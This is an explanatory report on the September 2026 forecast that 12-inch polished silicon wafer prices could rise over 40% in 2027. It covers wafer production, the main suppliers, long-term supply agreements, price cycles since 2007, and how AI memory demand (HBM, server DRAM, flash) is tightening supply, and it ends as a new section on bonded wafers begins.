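# The forecast that 12-inch silicon wafer prices could rise over 40% in 2027

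## What a 12-inch silicon wafer is and how it is priced

Chip makers could pay over 40% more for 12-inch polished silicon wafers in new contracts for 2027, according to an industry survey published by Taiwan's *Commercial Times* on 23 September 2026. *半导体12英寸硅片长约“涨声”起 部分涨幅或超50%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, summarised the survey that evening. Five days later, *12-inch polished Silicon Wafer Prices could rise over 40% in 2027* (2026), from the technology site TweakTown, linked the rise to growing demand for AI chips.

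A silicon wafer is a thin, round slice of a single silicon crystal. Chip makers build circuits on its surface and then cut the wafer into chips. The forecast concerns blank wafers. "Twelve-inch" is the industry's name for a wafer 300 mm across, the largest size in commercial production. *矽晶圓概念股有哪些？* (林, 2026), an industry guide for Taiwanese investors, reports that AI processors and the main kinds of memory chip are made on 12-inch wafers, while many car, power and industrial chips are made on 8-inch or smaller ones.

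A 12-inch wafer is cheaper to use than an 8-inch one. It has 2.25 times the area but yields about 2.5 times as many chips, because a smaller share of it is wasted at the rim. *西安奕材（688783.SH） 新股覆盖研究* (李, 2025), by an analyst at the Chinese broker Huajin Securities, gives the 2.5 figure and says that chips with features of 90 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or less generally need 12-inch wafers. The 12-inch share of all wafer area shipped worldwide rose from 64% in 2018 to 76% in 2024.

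### From polysilicon to a blank disc

The raw material is polysilicon, very pure silicon made up of many small crystals. Wafer makers buy it from chemical companies such as Wacker of Germany and Tokuyama of Japan.

Crystal pulling turns this material into one large crystal. The wafer maker melts the polysilicon in a quartz crucible at a little over 1,400°C and adds a trace of boron or phosphorus, which sets how well the finished silicon conducts. A machine lowers a small seed crystal to touch the melt, then slowly pulls it up while rotating it. Liquid silicon freezes onto the seed in the same atomic arrangement, so the whole ingot grows as a single crystal. Pulling an ingot takes days. If the temperature or pulling speed drifts, gaps open in the lattice or oxygen from the crucible gathers in clumps, and either defect can spoil a chip.

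Grinding machines then bring the ingot to an exact diameter, and wire saws slice it into discs a little under a millimetre thick. Sawing roughens the faces and damages the crystal just beneath them, so the maker rounds off the edges, grinds both faces flat and etches away the damaged layer with chemicals.

Polishing with soft pads and a fine chemical slurry gives the disc its mirror finish. The disc must be flat because chip makers print circuits by projecting an image onto it, and on the most advanced chips a bump or dip of some tens of nanometres is enough to blur the finest lines. After cleaning and inspection, the disc is ready for sale as a polished wafer.

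Makers turn some polished wafers into epitaxial wafers by heating them to over 1,000°C in a sealed chamber and passing a silicon-bearing gas over them. Silicon atoms from the gas settle on the surface and continue the crystal upward, forming a layer that is usually a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. This epitaxial layer has fewer defects than the crystal below it, and the maker can give it a different electrical resistance. An epitaxial wafer costs more to make than a polished wafer of the same grade because the added step requires extra equipment and time.

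### Which chips use which wafer

National Silicon Industry Group (NSIG), a large Shanghai wafer maker, says its 12-inch polished wafers go mainly into memory chips, and its 12-inch epitaxial wafers mainly into power devices and logic chips, which carry out computations. NSIG gave this breakdown in 2026, when it had to explain its losses to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Its answers appear in a letter from its auditors, 立信会计师事务所's *关于上海硅产业集团股份有限公司2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复* (2026).

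The industry association SEMI (2026) makes the same distinction in its report on 2025 shipments, which attributes the year's growth to epitaxial wafers for logic and polished wafers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside AI processors. An AI accelerator therefore uses both kinds, epitaxial for the processor and polished for the memory. The distinction matters for the forecast because the September survey showed prices rising far more steeply for polished wafers than for epitaxial ones.

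### Bare and processed wafers

Journalists use "wafer price" for two different products. Wafer makers sell bare wafers, which are blank discs, for about $100 each, based on the calculation at the end of this section. Foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, sell processed wafers, which have finished circuits on them. These cost thousands of dollars each, or tens of thousands if they come from the most advanced production lines. Foundries negotiate these prices privately with each customer.

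Bare and processed wafers are both called "wafers", so reports about their prices are easily confused. DIGITIMES's *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* describes "planned 2027 wafer price increases", but these apply to the processed wafers TSMC sells. The September forecast is about the bare wafers TSMC buys, so the rise it predicts would increase TSMC's costs.

### The companies that make them

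Five companies supply most 12-inch wafers: Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put the five leading companies' share of the 12-inch market at over 80% when it announced a proposed subsidy for GlobalWafers' American plants. 李 puts their share at about 80% of shipments in 2024 but only 72% of capacity. The gap is probably because the capacity figure counts plants at their full planned output, which several newer companies had not yet reached.

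Individual companies' shares are less certain. Morningstar's *SUMCO Corp Analysis* ranks SUMCO second in the world, with around 20% of the market for chip-grade wafers of all sizes. According to 李, the two largest producers together account for about half of 12-inch capacity and shipments. If SUMCO's share of 12-inch wafers is close to its overall share, Shin-Etsu has roughly 30%, and GlobalWafers, Siltronic and SK Siltron together have about another 30%. These estimates combine figures measured on different bases, and SUMCO's share of the 12-inch market could well be higher than its overall share.

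Focus Taiwan's *GlobalWafers, Micron reach consensus on long-term partnership deal* (2026) ranks GlobalWafers as the third-largest supplier. GlobalWafers also owns shares in Siltronic, so the five companies are not fully independent of one another. 林 reports that a revaluation of that holding lifted GlobalWafers' profit in the second quarter of 2026.

The challengers are Chinese, and 李 counted seven of meaningful size in September 2025. The largest, Xi'an Eswin, ranked sixth in the world in 2024 with about 6% of 12-inch shipments. By the end of 2025 its share was about 6.8%, it could make over 850,000 wafers a month, and its customers included TSMC and the American memory maker Micron, as 张 reports in *AI算力狂飙催生百亿需求，半导体硅片涨价拐点确认*. In June 2026 its monthly output and sales passed one million wafers, according to 中财网's *半导体12英寸硅片供需趋紧 2027年长约涨价趋势逐步确立* (2026).

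NSIG reported capacity of 850,000 wafers a month for 2025, the same as Xi'an Eswin. Leon Micro is smaller and, by contrast, got about two-thirds of its 12-inch revenue from epitaxial wafers in the first half of 2026. Growth has been expensive for these companies. In 2025, when prices fell, NSIG spent about 15% more making its 12-inch wafers than it earned from selling them.

### Spot prices and long-term agreements

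A chip maker can buy wafers at the spot price, which is the price for wafers bought now, or sign a long-term agreement that fixes volumes and prices for several years. Both sides have reasons to want an agreement: the wafer maker has to pay for a plant years before it earns anything from it, and the chip maker cannot switch suppliers quickly. Testing and approving a new source of high-grade 12-inch wafers takes one to two years, according to NSIG in the letter from 立信会计师事务所.

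The main clauses in such contracts are minimum-volume and prepayment clauses. Under a minimum-volume clause, the customer must take an agreed number of wafers each year or pay for them anyway. Under a prepayment clause, the customer pays part of the price in advance. The wafer maker can spend this money on new equipment and later deducts it from the bills for delivered wafers. Prepayment reduces how much the wafer maker needs to borrow and gives the customer a strong reason to stay with that supplier.

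Micron's deal with GlobalWafers is the most prominent recent example, though it departs from this pattern. In July 2026, GlobalWafers announced a "mutual intent" to sign a 10-year supply agreement, along with $500 million of financing from Micron for GlobalWafers' American operations (GlobalWafers, 2026). The agreement would be GlobalWafers' longest and potentially its largest, according to *Micron's 10-year deal with GlobalWafers signals tighter 12-inch supply* (Chen, 2026). The deal appeals to Micron because it is expanding its own production in the United States, where GlobalWafers' plant in Sherman, Texas, is the only source of advanced 12-inch wafers, according to *Micron commits $500 million to GlobalWafers' Texas wafer plant* (James, 2026).

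林 describes the $500 million as a private purchase of convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, so it is not strictly a prepayment. On those terms, GlobalWafers would owe Micron money or stock, and Micron would still pay for each wafer on delivery.

How firmly these agreements bind the parties is disputed. In the letter from 立信会计师事务所, NSIG says the whole industry works mostly on short orders. It says annual framework agreements settle who may supply, how prices will be set and who gets priority, but don't fix quantities. Binding orders are placed monthly and typically cover the next one to six months. NSIG adds that chip makers became more cautious after the market turned down in late 2022. They cut their wafer stocks from over 90 days' worth to between 45 and 60, and refused to commit to purchases more than half a year ahead, as some had paid heavily for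 cancelled orders.

This account calls for some caution. NSIG gave it to justify writing down two subsidiaries that make wafers of 8 inches or less and had only short-term orders. It doesn't fit the large 12-inch suppliers well, because their managers regularly talk to investors about multi-year agreements. But it does show what happens to volume commitments in a slump.

The same thing may be happening at SUMCO. An anonymous Korean compilation of company earnings calls, *웨이퍼 3사(SUMCO, Shin-Etsu, GlobalWafers) LTA 만기 및 가격 협상 타임라인* (2026), reports that SUMCO is extending its current agreements with memory makers because they took fewer wafers than they had agreed to. If that is right, minimum volumes are less binding than the contracts suggest, because the supplier extends the old contract to give the customer more time to take the wafers.

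According to the same compilation, SUMCO's next agreements will come in 2027 or 2028 with memory makers and in 2028 or later with logic makers, while Shin-Etsu's existing contracts run mainly through 2027. The compilation is anonymous, so these dates are only a lead. Whatever the exact dates, an increase in the price of new contracts reaches each customer only when its old contract ends. The average price that chip makers pay in 2027 could therefore rise by much less than the price in contracts signed for that year.

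Spot prices affect these negotiations. When wafers cost less on the spot market than under contract, customers can argue for a discount or for buying less under the contract. When spot wafers cost more, suppliers can argue for higher contract prices. 金融界 cites analysts who expected spot prices to overtake existing contract prices in the fourth quarter of 2026 and so support higher prices in 2027 contracts. This implies that spot buyers were generally still paying less than contract customers in September, although spot prices were already rising.

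A supplier that expects prices to keep rising may also prefer to wait before signing long-term agreements. As late as November 2026, Morningstar analyst Phelix Lee judged SUMCO's prices too low to justify such agreements.

### What an average wafer costs

The industry measures shipments by area, in millions of square inches (MSI), because wafers come in different sizes. SEMI reported shipments of 12,973 MSI and revenue of $11.4 billion for 2025, an average of about $0.88 per square inch. A 12-inch (300 mm) wafer has an area of about 110 square inches, so it would cost about $96 at that average price.

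The revenue figure depends on which products are counted. NSIG cites a market of $12.7 billion for the same year, including $1.27 billion from silicon-on-insulator wafers, a speciality product with an insulating layer buried under the surface. Without those wafers the total is $11.4 billion, which matches SEMI's figure, so SEMI evidently excludes them. TechInsights' *Silicon Wafer 300mm Drives Long-Term Growth* (2026) gives a higher estimate of $13.4 billion. Using SEMI's figure for wafer area, that would be $113 per 12-inch wafer, though TechInsights may not be counting the same products.

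The effect of wafer size is more predictable. The $0.88 is an average over wafers of all diameters, and 李 notes that 12-inch wafers cost more per square inch than 8-inch ones, so the true average for a 12-inch wafer must be above $96. It must also be below about $126, which is what 12-inch wafers would have averaged in 2025 if they had brought in all of the revenue and made up about 76% of the area, as they did in 2024. If smaller wafers sold for half as much per square inch, for example, the average 12-inch wafer would have sold for about $109.

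This is difficult to check against a published price for a 12-inch polished wafer because suppliers treat their prices as confidential. When the Shanghai exchange asked NSIG for its prices by wafer type, the company provided an index in which each product's 2024 price equals 100. The index shows how prices changed, but not the actual prices.

Xi'an Eswin makes only 12-inch wafers, so its figures allow a rougher check. 李 puts its 2024 revenue at 2.12 billion yuan and its share of world 12-inch shipments at about 6%. SEMI's figures imply world shipments of around 85 million 12-inch wafers that year, so Xi'an Eswin sold about 5 million, at an average of about 415 yuan (a little under $60) each. The all-sizes average for 2024, calculated the same way as the $96, was about $103.

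Differences in grade explain part of that gap. Chip makers buy prime wafers to make chips on and cheaper test wafers to adjust and monitor their machines, and test wafers brought in 44% of Xi'an Eswin's revenue in 2024. The company was also a newcomer trying to win customers in a crowded home market. Even so, the comparison suggests that 12-inch wafer prices differ widely between suppliers, which an average doesn't show. An average also combines polished wafers with epitaxial ones, and wafers sold under contracts from the last boom with those sold at spot prices in a weak market.

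金融界's summary of the September survey gave percentage increases but no starting price. A 40% increase would add about $38 to the price of a wafer at the 2025 average and about $23 at Xi'an Eswin's 2024 price.

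## Shortages and gluts up to the end of 2025

Wafer prices move in long cycles because wafer makers cannot add supply quickly. When a shortage raises prices, several companies start building plants at once. The plants open two or three years later, often after demand has weakened. An idle plant still costs its owner money, so each company would rather sell cheaply than stop production, and prices fall until nobody wants to build. Then demand catches up and the next shortage begins. The industry went through this cycle twice in the twenty years before the September 2026 forecast.

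Dividing SEMI's yearly revenue totals by its area totals gives a rough price for each stage. The table takes its figures for the years to 2018 from SEMI's *Annual Silicon Shipments Hit Record High, Market Exceeds $10 Billion* (2019), those for 2019 from SEMI's count for that year, and those for 2020 to 2024 from SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Start Recovery in Late 2024* (2025). These averages also change when customers switch to more expensive or cheaper kinds of wafer.

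| Year | Area shipped (MSI) | Revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per square inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 8,661 | 12.1 | $1.40 |
| 2009 | 6,707 | 6.7 | $1.00 |
| 2011 | 9,043 | 9.9 | $1.09 |
| 2016 | 10,738 | 7.2 | $0.67 |
| 2018 | 12,732 | 11.4 | $0.89 |
| 2019 | 11,810 | 11.2 | $0.94 |
| 2020 | 12,407 | 11.2 | $0.90 |
| 2022 | 14,713 | 13.8 | $0.94 |
| 2023 | 12,602 | 12.3 | $0.98 |
| 2024 | 12,266 | 11.5 | $0.94 |
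| 2025 | 12,973 | 11.4 | $0.88 |

### The expansion before 2008 and the long price fall

Wafer revenue grew by more than 20% in both 2006 and 2007, according to Semiconductor Digest (2009), and the large producers added capacity, expecting that growth to continue. In September 2006, Shin-Etsu decided to greatly increase its 12-inch capacity, according to *信越化学、300mmウエハー生産能力の大幅増強を決定* (2006) on the Japanese industry site knak.jp. SUMCO was then bidding for control of a rival, Komatsu Electronic Metals, whose Taiwanese subsidiary was building a plant to make 100,000 12-inch wafers a month. SUMCO also made large expansions to its own capacity in 2007 and 2008, according to the procurement consultancy GEP (2018).

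The financial crisis hit just as this capacity arrived. Shipments fell 34% in the last quarter of 2008. The trade magazine Electronic Design reported that in 2009 shipments fell 18% and revenue fell 41%. The average price therefore dropped by nearly 30% in a year.

Wafer shipments in 2010 were 40% higher than in 2009 and well above the 2007 level, but the average price recovered only to $1.04 per square inch and began falling again after 2011. In 2015 the industry shipped a record area of silicon but earned 6% less than in 2014, which SEMI put down to further price declines and exchange rates. In 2016 wafer makers sold 24% more silicon than in 2007 but earned 40% less from it. GEP traces this eight-year slack period to the plants of 2007 and 2008.

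Weaker companies sold out to stronger ones. The industry had more than 20 suppliers in the 1990s and five large ones by 2017, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Silicon Wafers*. GlobalWafers bought the American producer SunEdison Semiconductor in 2016, and the South Korean group SK agreed to buy control of LG Siltron (now SK Siltron) the following year. Richard Winegarner of the research firm Sage Concepts called the SK deal "more of a rescue". The remaining suppliers said prices were too low to pay for new 12-inch plants, so they mostly stopped adding them.

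### The shortage of 2017 and 2018

By the summer of 2017 SUMCO was rationing wafers of every size among its customers. Buyers responded by signing long-term contracts and paying a premium. The consultancy TECHCET (2018) found that prices had risen by more than 20% during 2017, an increase the industry had not seen for a decade.

In *2017年12月期 決算説明会* (2018), a presentation to investors, SUMCO reported that 12-inch wafer prices had risen by a little over 20% in a year. It expected about 20% more in 2018, which would put prices at the end of that year over 40% above those at the end of 2016. SUMCO called these increases 値戻し, a return to earlier prices. SEMI's average price, which includes smaller wafers, rose by 33% between 2016 and 2018.

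A 40% rise in 12-inch prices therefore has a precedent, but that rise took two years instead of one and started from the lowest prices in the table. Prices may have risen faster in parts of the market in 2017, when the technology site DV Hardware, citing DIGITIMES, reported that some 12-inch prices had gone up by as much as 50% since the start of the year. SUMCO's lower figure probably reflects sales to its large contract customers, while the higher figure probably reflects sales to buyers who needed wafers at short notice.

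Higher prices raised profit much more than they raised sales, because they added revenue without adding cost. SUMCO's sales rose 23% in 2017 and its operating profit tripled, from 14 billion to 42 billion yen.

Even so, few producers rushed to add capacity. DV Hardware reported that they remembered the oversupply that followed the expansion of 2006 and 2007. TECHCET expected supply to lag behind demand from 2018, possibly through 2021, but this forecast proved wrong in 2019, when shipments fell 7%. SEMI attributed the decline to a soft memory market and to customers running down their stocks. Revenue fell only 2%, so the average price kept rising, probably because contracts signed during the shortage had committed customers to higher prices.

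### The pandemic agreements

Carmakers and electronics companies ran short of chips in 2021, and chip makers feared that wafers would run out next. In August GlobalWafers said it had secured over NT$100 billion ($3.6 billion) of orders under long-term agreements (Taipei Times, 2021). Most customers wanted a guaranteed supply for at least three years. GlobalWafers usually asked them to pay 20 to 30% of the order in advance and set prices above its average to cover rising costs and the depreciation of new equipment. By November customers were seeking contracts of three to eight years, longer and at higher prices than in the 2017–18 upturn (Taipei Times, 2021).

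The prepayments show how fast these commitments grew. GlobalWafers held about NT$19 billion of customers' money in June 2021 and NT$28.6 billion at the end of that year, when its capacity through 2024 was "basically sold out", as its chairwoman, Doris Hsu, told investors (Taipei Times, 2022). The total reached NT$38.2 billion by September 2022 (Taipei Times, 2022) and a record NT$39.7 billion at the end of that year (Chen, *GlobalWafers sees customers' advance payments top US$1 billion*). If customers had paid 20 to 30% up front, the orders behind that last figure were worth roughly NT$130 billion to NT$200 billion, or two to three times GlobalWafers' 2021 revenue.

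SUMCO had five-year contracts with customers at fixed prices and quantities, its chief executive, Mayuki Hashimoto, said in a Nikkei Asia report reproduced in SVMI's *Japanese silicon wafer maker Sumco plans $2bn expansion*. In February 2022 the company had orders for all the 12-inch wafers it could make through 2026, according to The Japan Times (2022). The company said that prices had risen 10% in 2021 and would keep rising until at least 2024. Jeong, in *Japanese Semiconductor Material Giants Initiate Price Hikes*, citing the Japanese business daily Nihon Keizai Shimbun, put the increase in SUMCO's long-term contract prices at about 30% from 2022 to 2024.

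SEMI's average price in dollars rose much less than that, from $0.89 in 2021 to $0.98 in 2023, and then fell. The exchange rate may explain part of the difference. A dollar bought about 112 yen when SUMCO announced its expansion in 2021 and 147 yen in the third quarter of 2025, so a 30% increase in a contract priced in yen would have left the dollar price roughly unchanged. Older contracts that had not yet expired would also have held the average down.

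The agreements gave producers the confidence to build. In the autumn of 2021, SUMCO announced 228.7 billion yen (about $2 billion) of new 12-inch capacity, most of it for a plant in Saga Prefecture that would open in stages from late 2023. Kelly (2021) reported in *Japan's SUMCO to raise $1.1 billion from new shares* that the company planned to sell 128 billion yen of new shares to help pay for the expansion. GlobalWafers tried to expand by buying Siltronic, but the takeover failed in early 2022 because it did not get regulatory approval. The two companies then expanded separately, GlobalWafers through a NT$100 billion programme that included a 12-inch plant in Italy as well as the new plant in Texas, and Siltronic through a plant in Singapore.

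Customers paid for some of these projects directly. The American foundry GlobalFoundries signed an agreement in 2021 that included nearly $210 million to expand a GlobalWafers site in Missouri, according to the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *GLOBALFOUNDRIES and GlobalWafers Partnering to Expand Semiconductor Wafer Supply*. But prepayments usually covered only a small part of the spending. Siltronic held €425 million in prepayments in September 2022, and its capital spending in 2022 and 2023 came to nearly €2.4 billion. Siltronic told investors that customers had also committed to buy 80% of the Singapore plant's output during start-up. That left the company exposed if those customers later needed fewer wafers.

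When SUMCO announced its expansion during the shortage, the trade publication eeNews Europe warned that the new capacity pointed to a surplus in 2023 and 2024.

### How the shortage turned into a glut

In 2022 the wafer industry shipped more silicon and took in more revenue than ever before, according to SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Set New Records in 2022* (2023). Revenue had not passed its 2007 record until 2021, according to SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Set New Records in 2021* (2022).

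Some of that record demand was for wafers that chip makers didn't yet need. SMM's *Silicon Wafer Spot Price Fell for First Time in Three Years* blamed the drop on "excessive hoarding". Prices fell first for the smallest wafers. Twelve-inch spot prices were still fairly steady, but buyers had started asking for reductions.

Shipments then fell 14.3% in 2023. SEMI (2024) reported that shipments of 12-inch polished wafers fell 13%, while those of 12-inch epitaxial wafers fell 5%. Siltronic's chief executive, Michael Heckmeier, said in the company's *Annual Report 2023* that the markets for finished electronics had been "practically stable" that year, and that wafer sales fell because customers were using up stocks they had built during the pandemic. He had an interest in describing the slump as temporary, and the supervisory board gave a gloomier account in the same report, citing low demand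 for smartphones and computers. Both causes probably contributed.

Prices did not fall at first. The 2023 average of $0.98 per square inch was the highest since 2011. About two-thirds of Siltronic's sales came under long-term agreements that largely fixed both price and quantity, and Heckmeier credited these with keeping its prices stable. Customers got relief by delaying deliveries instead, and Siltronic expected them to continue doing so in 2024.

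Postponed deliveries still arrived eventually, however, so the agreements kept adding to stocks long after the shortage had ended. Daniel Wu, who runs the Taiwanese materials company TSC, said in TrendForce's *Mature-Node Prices May Rebound in 2026* (2026) that many chip makers went on accepting wafers to honour their contracts even though their warehouses were full. When they had no room left, they went back to the supplier to renegotiate, offering to take either fewer wafers at the agreed price or the agreed number at a lower price, both of which reduced the supplier's earnings.

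Another flaw in SUMCO's contracts was that they set only a total number of wafers, because nobody knew in 2021 how many would be for the most advanced chips and how many for older designs. Demand for the advanced grade then exceeded supply, so customers had to fill their quotas with wafers for older chips. "Our customers have no choice but to buy legacy wafers," Hashimoto told analysts in February 2026, according to Stock Alarm's transcript of the call. SUMCO's charts showed that logic chip makers were still buying more wafers than they were putting into production.

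Memory makers started with the larger stockpile. After the pandemic, their stocks of raw materials, including wafers, rose to five times the normal level relative to sales, according to the analyst Sungho Yoon in SEMI's *2025 Silicon Wafer Market* (2025). This ratio somewhat overstates the stockpile because it also rises when memory sales fall. Memory makers reduced the ratio substantially in 2023 and 2024, but not to its pre-pandemic level. By February 2026, Hashimoto no longer expected large adjustments in memory and thought the remaining excess was mainly in wafers for older logic chips.

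Yoon wrote in April 2025 that all five leading producers had new sites ready to increase output and needed to keep them busy to cover depreciation. Chinese producers were also shifting investment from 8-inch to 12-inch wafers and competing hard on price. Yoon thought long-term agreements would gradually matter less, since customers with plenty of suppliers have little reason to commit.

In November 2025, Hashimoto said in Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that demand for 12-inch wafers had returned to its 2022 peak, when the whole industry was running at full capacity. By his measure, the surplus was the capacity producers had added since then.

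### 2025: more wafers for less money

SEMI reported that wafer shipments rose 5.8% in 2025 while revenue fell 1.2%. The change in revenue per square inch is the ratio of the two:

0.988 ÷ 1.058 = 0.934

This is a fall of about 6.6%. The totals in the table give 6.3% because SEMI rounds published revenue to the nearest $0.1 billion. The average of $0.88 was 37% below the 2007 level, before adjusting for inflation.

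The fall came despite strong demand for AI chips, which then used too few wafers to lift the whole market. Wafers for the most advanced chips, including those for AI, brought in only about 20% of SUMCO's 12-inch revenue. Demand from carmakers, industrial companies and consumer electronics was weak. By Hashimoto's figures, 12-inch volumes rose 9% in 2025, just enough to undo the losses of 2023. Eight-inch volumes fell for the third year in a row, to about two-thirds of their 2022 level.

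The price cuts fell mostly on wafers sold outside long-term agreements. SUMCO said that its customers were largely respecting contract prices, which were flat, while prices for ordinary 8-inch wafers declined. Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* also reported price pressure outside its long-term contracts. If two-thirds of all wafers, the share Siltronic reported for 2023, had sold at unchanged contract prices, prices for the other third would have had to fall by about 20% to lower the average by 6.6%. The true figure depends on the mix of products and on how many contracts customers renegotiated, but this calculation suggests that spot buyers were getting much larger discounts than the average shows.

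TechInsights, by contrast, counted $13.4 billion in revenue for 2025, 0.7% more than the year before. If its total includes silicon-on-insulator wafers, they explain about $1.3 billion of the $2 billion gap with SEMI's total, and the rest has no clear explanation. The two disagree less about growth than their revenue figures suggest, because TechInsights also found that shipments grew faster than revenue and that pricing held the market back. If the wafer area it counted grew 5.8%, as SEMI's did, its revenue per square inch fell by nearly 5%.

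SUMCO's sales rose 3.3% to 409.7 billion yen in 2025, but its operating profit fell from 36.9 billion yen to 1.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Sumco -2025 group results*. After interest, tax and other items, it lost 11.7 billion yen. In 2022, it made an operating profit of 109.7 billion yen on only slightly higher sales, according to Envalith's *SUMCO CORPORATION*.

Depreciation, which spreads the cost of a plant over the years it is used, explains nearly all of the fall in SUMCO's operating profit in 2025. Depreciation rose by 36.7 billion yen and operating profit fell by 35.6 billion yen, so earnings before depreciation hardly changed. The extra sales added little, partly because SUMCO sold relatively more polished wafers, which earn it slightly less than epitaxial ones, and partly because spot prices slipped. SUMCO's result is therefore better evidence of overbuilding than of falling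 prices. The company had already paid for the added capacity, but demand was no higher than in 2022, so it had no extra profit to offset the depreciation.

Siltronic had the same trouble, but worse. It sold a larger area of wafers in 2025 than in 2024, yet its sales fell almost 5%. Siltronic attributed over a third of that decline to closing a production line for small wafers, and the rest to 8-inch stocks, lower prices outside its agreements and a weaker dollar. Depreciation on the Singapore plant began during the year, once customers had approved its wafers. Siltronic's total depreciation rose from about €239 million to €343 million, which helped turn an operating profit of €125 million into a loss of €26 million. At the end of 2021 the company held €573 million more in cash and securities than it owed, but four years later it had net debt of €837 million.

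SUMCO's capital spending fell from 214.9 billion yen in 2024 to 79.9 billion in 2025, and it planned to modernise old plants instead of starting another large expansion. Siltronic slowed its build-up in Singapore because demand was lower than it had originally expected.

### What the industry expected at the end of 2025

In its annual forecast in October, SEMI (2025) expected shipments of 12,824 MSI for 2025, slightly below the final count, and then steady growth to a record 15,485 MSI in 2028. Reaching that record, 5% above the 2022 peak, would require growth of about 6.5% a year. The forecast was based on wafer makers' own estimates and covered only wafer area, so it did not predict a recovery in prices.

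In April 2025, SEMI analyst Yoon had considered less steady growth most likely, with shipments rising by about 5% in both 2025 and 2026, falling by 6.2% in 2027 and recovering by 9.8% in 2028. Applied to the 2024 total, those rates give roughly 14,000 MSI in 2028, about 10% less than SEMI's October forecast.

The producers were cautious as well. Siltronic expected its sales to fall again in 2026 and saw no end to price pressure outside its contracts. Hashimoto thought customers would need until the end of 2026 to clear their surplus wafers for older chips, and that volumes would start to grow gradually from the middle of that year. He said the end of SUMCO's current agreements was "a long way off", but the expiry of agreements from the pandemic later became part of the case for higher prices in 2027.

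During the February 2026 call, Go Miyamoto, an analyst at SMBC Nikko Securities, said South Korean memory makers had just reported operating margins of 58% while SUMCO and Siltronic were losing money. He asked Hashimoto whether wafer makers could seek a share of those profits. Hashimoto replied that in 40 years in the industry he had never seen a price increase succeed because the customer was doing well. He said only a shortage would raise prices, and he thought a shortage was especially hard to foresee in polished wafers, where many of SUMCO's competitors had added capacity. In the September 2026 survey, polished wafers had the steepest price increases.

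## How AI chips raised demand for polished wafers by mid-2026

By the summer of 2026, SUMCO was shipping more 12-inch wafers than ever, and some of its customers were stocking up because they feared a shortage. Only months earlier, Hashimoto had doubted that polished wafers would run short. AI data centres account for much of the change. They use polished wafers mainly for memory, with smaller amounts going into bonded chips and the packages that hold a processor and its memory together.

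### High-bandwidth memory

DRAM is a computer's working memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips with thousands of connections running vertically through it. These connections let an AI processor read data much faster than it could from ordinary memory modules, but the stack uses far more silicon.

Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the "trade ratio" between HBM and DDR5, the standard DRAM in new servers and PCs, at 3 to 1. This means a wafer Micron uses for HBM yields about a third as many bits as one it uses for DDR5. By May 2026 the ratio was above 3 to 1 and rising with each generation of HBM, according to Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, whose remarks appear in Otto (2026), in *Micron*. HardverFokusz.hu's *2028-ig tarthat a globális szilíciumostya-hiány* (2026), summarizing SUMCO's views, gives a ratio of 4 to 1 for the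 memory used in AI, which may refer to newer HBM.

HBM needs more wafer area per bit than DDR5, partly because each HBM chip uses some of its area for vertical connections and a very wide interface. The larger chips needed to hold the same number of bits are also more likely to contain defects. Stacking causes further losses, because one bad layer or joint can ruin a stack of otherwise good chips. If each layer has a 98% chance of success, a 12-layer stack works 78% of the time (0.98¹²) and a 16-layer stack 72%.

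Micron doesn't publish a breakdown of its ratio, but plausible numbers come close to it. Suppose that HBM needs twice the area per bit, that 80% of HBM chips work compared with 95% of DDR5 chips, and that 78% of stacks survive:

2 × (0.95 ÷ 0.80) ÷ 0.78 ≈ 3.0

Taller stacks and wider interfaces push each of these terms in the wrong direction, which would explain why the ratio keeps rising.

A high trade ratio doesn't automatically increase demand for bare wafers. A memory factory can process only so many wafers a month. If it is already full, switching from DDR5 to HBM produces fewer bits from the same number of wafers. It may even use fewer wafers, since HBM takes longer to process. The first result of the HBM boom was therefore a shortage of ordinary DRAM. Hashimoto made this point in February, when he told analysts that he didn't expect a spike in wafer volumes even though his customers'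 selling prices were rising.

Wafer demand grows when memory makers build new capacity to replace the lost bits. In Stock Alarm's transcript, Hashimoto estimated that this would take about 12 months, with gradual increases starting in late 2026 or early 2027 at the earliest. Micron expects the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027, and meaningful shipments from a site it bought in Taiwan at about the same time, according to Moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. Much of HBM's effect on wafer demand should therefore come in 2027, the year the price forecast covers.

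### Ordinary server memory and flash storage

AI servers also contain a lot of ordinary DRAM. In November 2025 Hashimoto estimated that HBM used 200,000 to 250,000 wafers a month across the industry, according to Alpha Spread. Three months later he put all the DRAM used in AI servers at 500,000 to 600,000 wafers a month. If the two estimates are comparable, HBM made up less than half of the total.

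Hashimoto expected AI servers to need 1.5 million DRAM wafers a month within three to four years, which implies growth of roughly 30 to 40% a year. Micron forecasts similar growth in HBM sales, about 40% a year, from $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028, but higher prices can also increase sales in dollars.

Other forecasts were higher. When OpenAI announced partnerships with the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix in October 2025, there was talk of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for OpenAI alone. Hashimoto thought the number was large and didn't use it in his own forecast.

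Flash memory (NAND) stores data in solid-state drives and keeps it without power. SUMCO estimates that training an AI model takes three to four times as much DRAM per server as running one, but running a model takes much more flash because the server has to search large databases and save each user's history. Hashimoto thought this would add about 200,000 flash wafers a month to demand. Although that is small compared with the DRAM figures, he thought it was enough to cause a shortage because memory makers had been converting flash production lines to DRAM.

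Demand for conventional servers is growing too. In June 2026 Micron expected industry server shipments to grow 15 to 20% in 2026, and shipments of servers without AI accelerators to grow by a mid-teens percentage. AlphaStreet's *Micron Technology Inc MU Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* attributes the growth to companies replacing old servers and to AI agents, which create work for ordinary processors as well as for accelerators.

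Each new generation of DRAM or flash fits more bits on a wafer, so wafer demand grows only if demand for bits grows faster than the number of bits per wafer. Hashimoto expected the two to cancel out in PCs, but he expected demand for bits in servers to grow so quickly that "scaling will not be able to keep pace".

### Wafers bonded to other wafers

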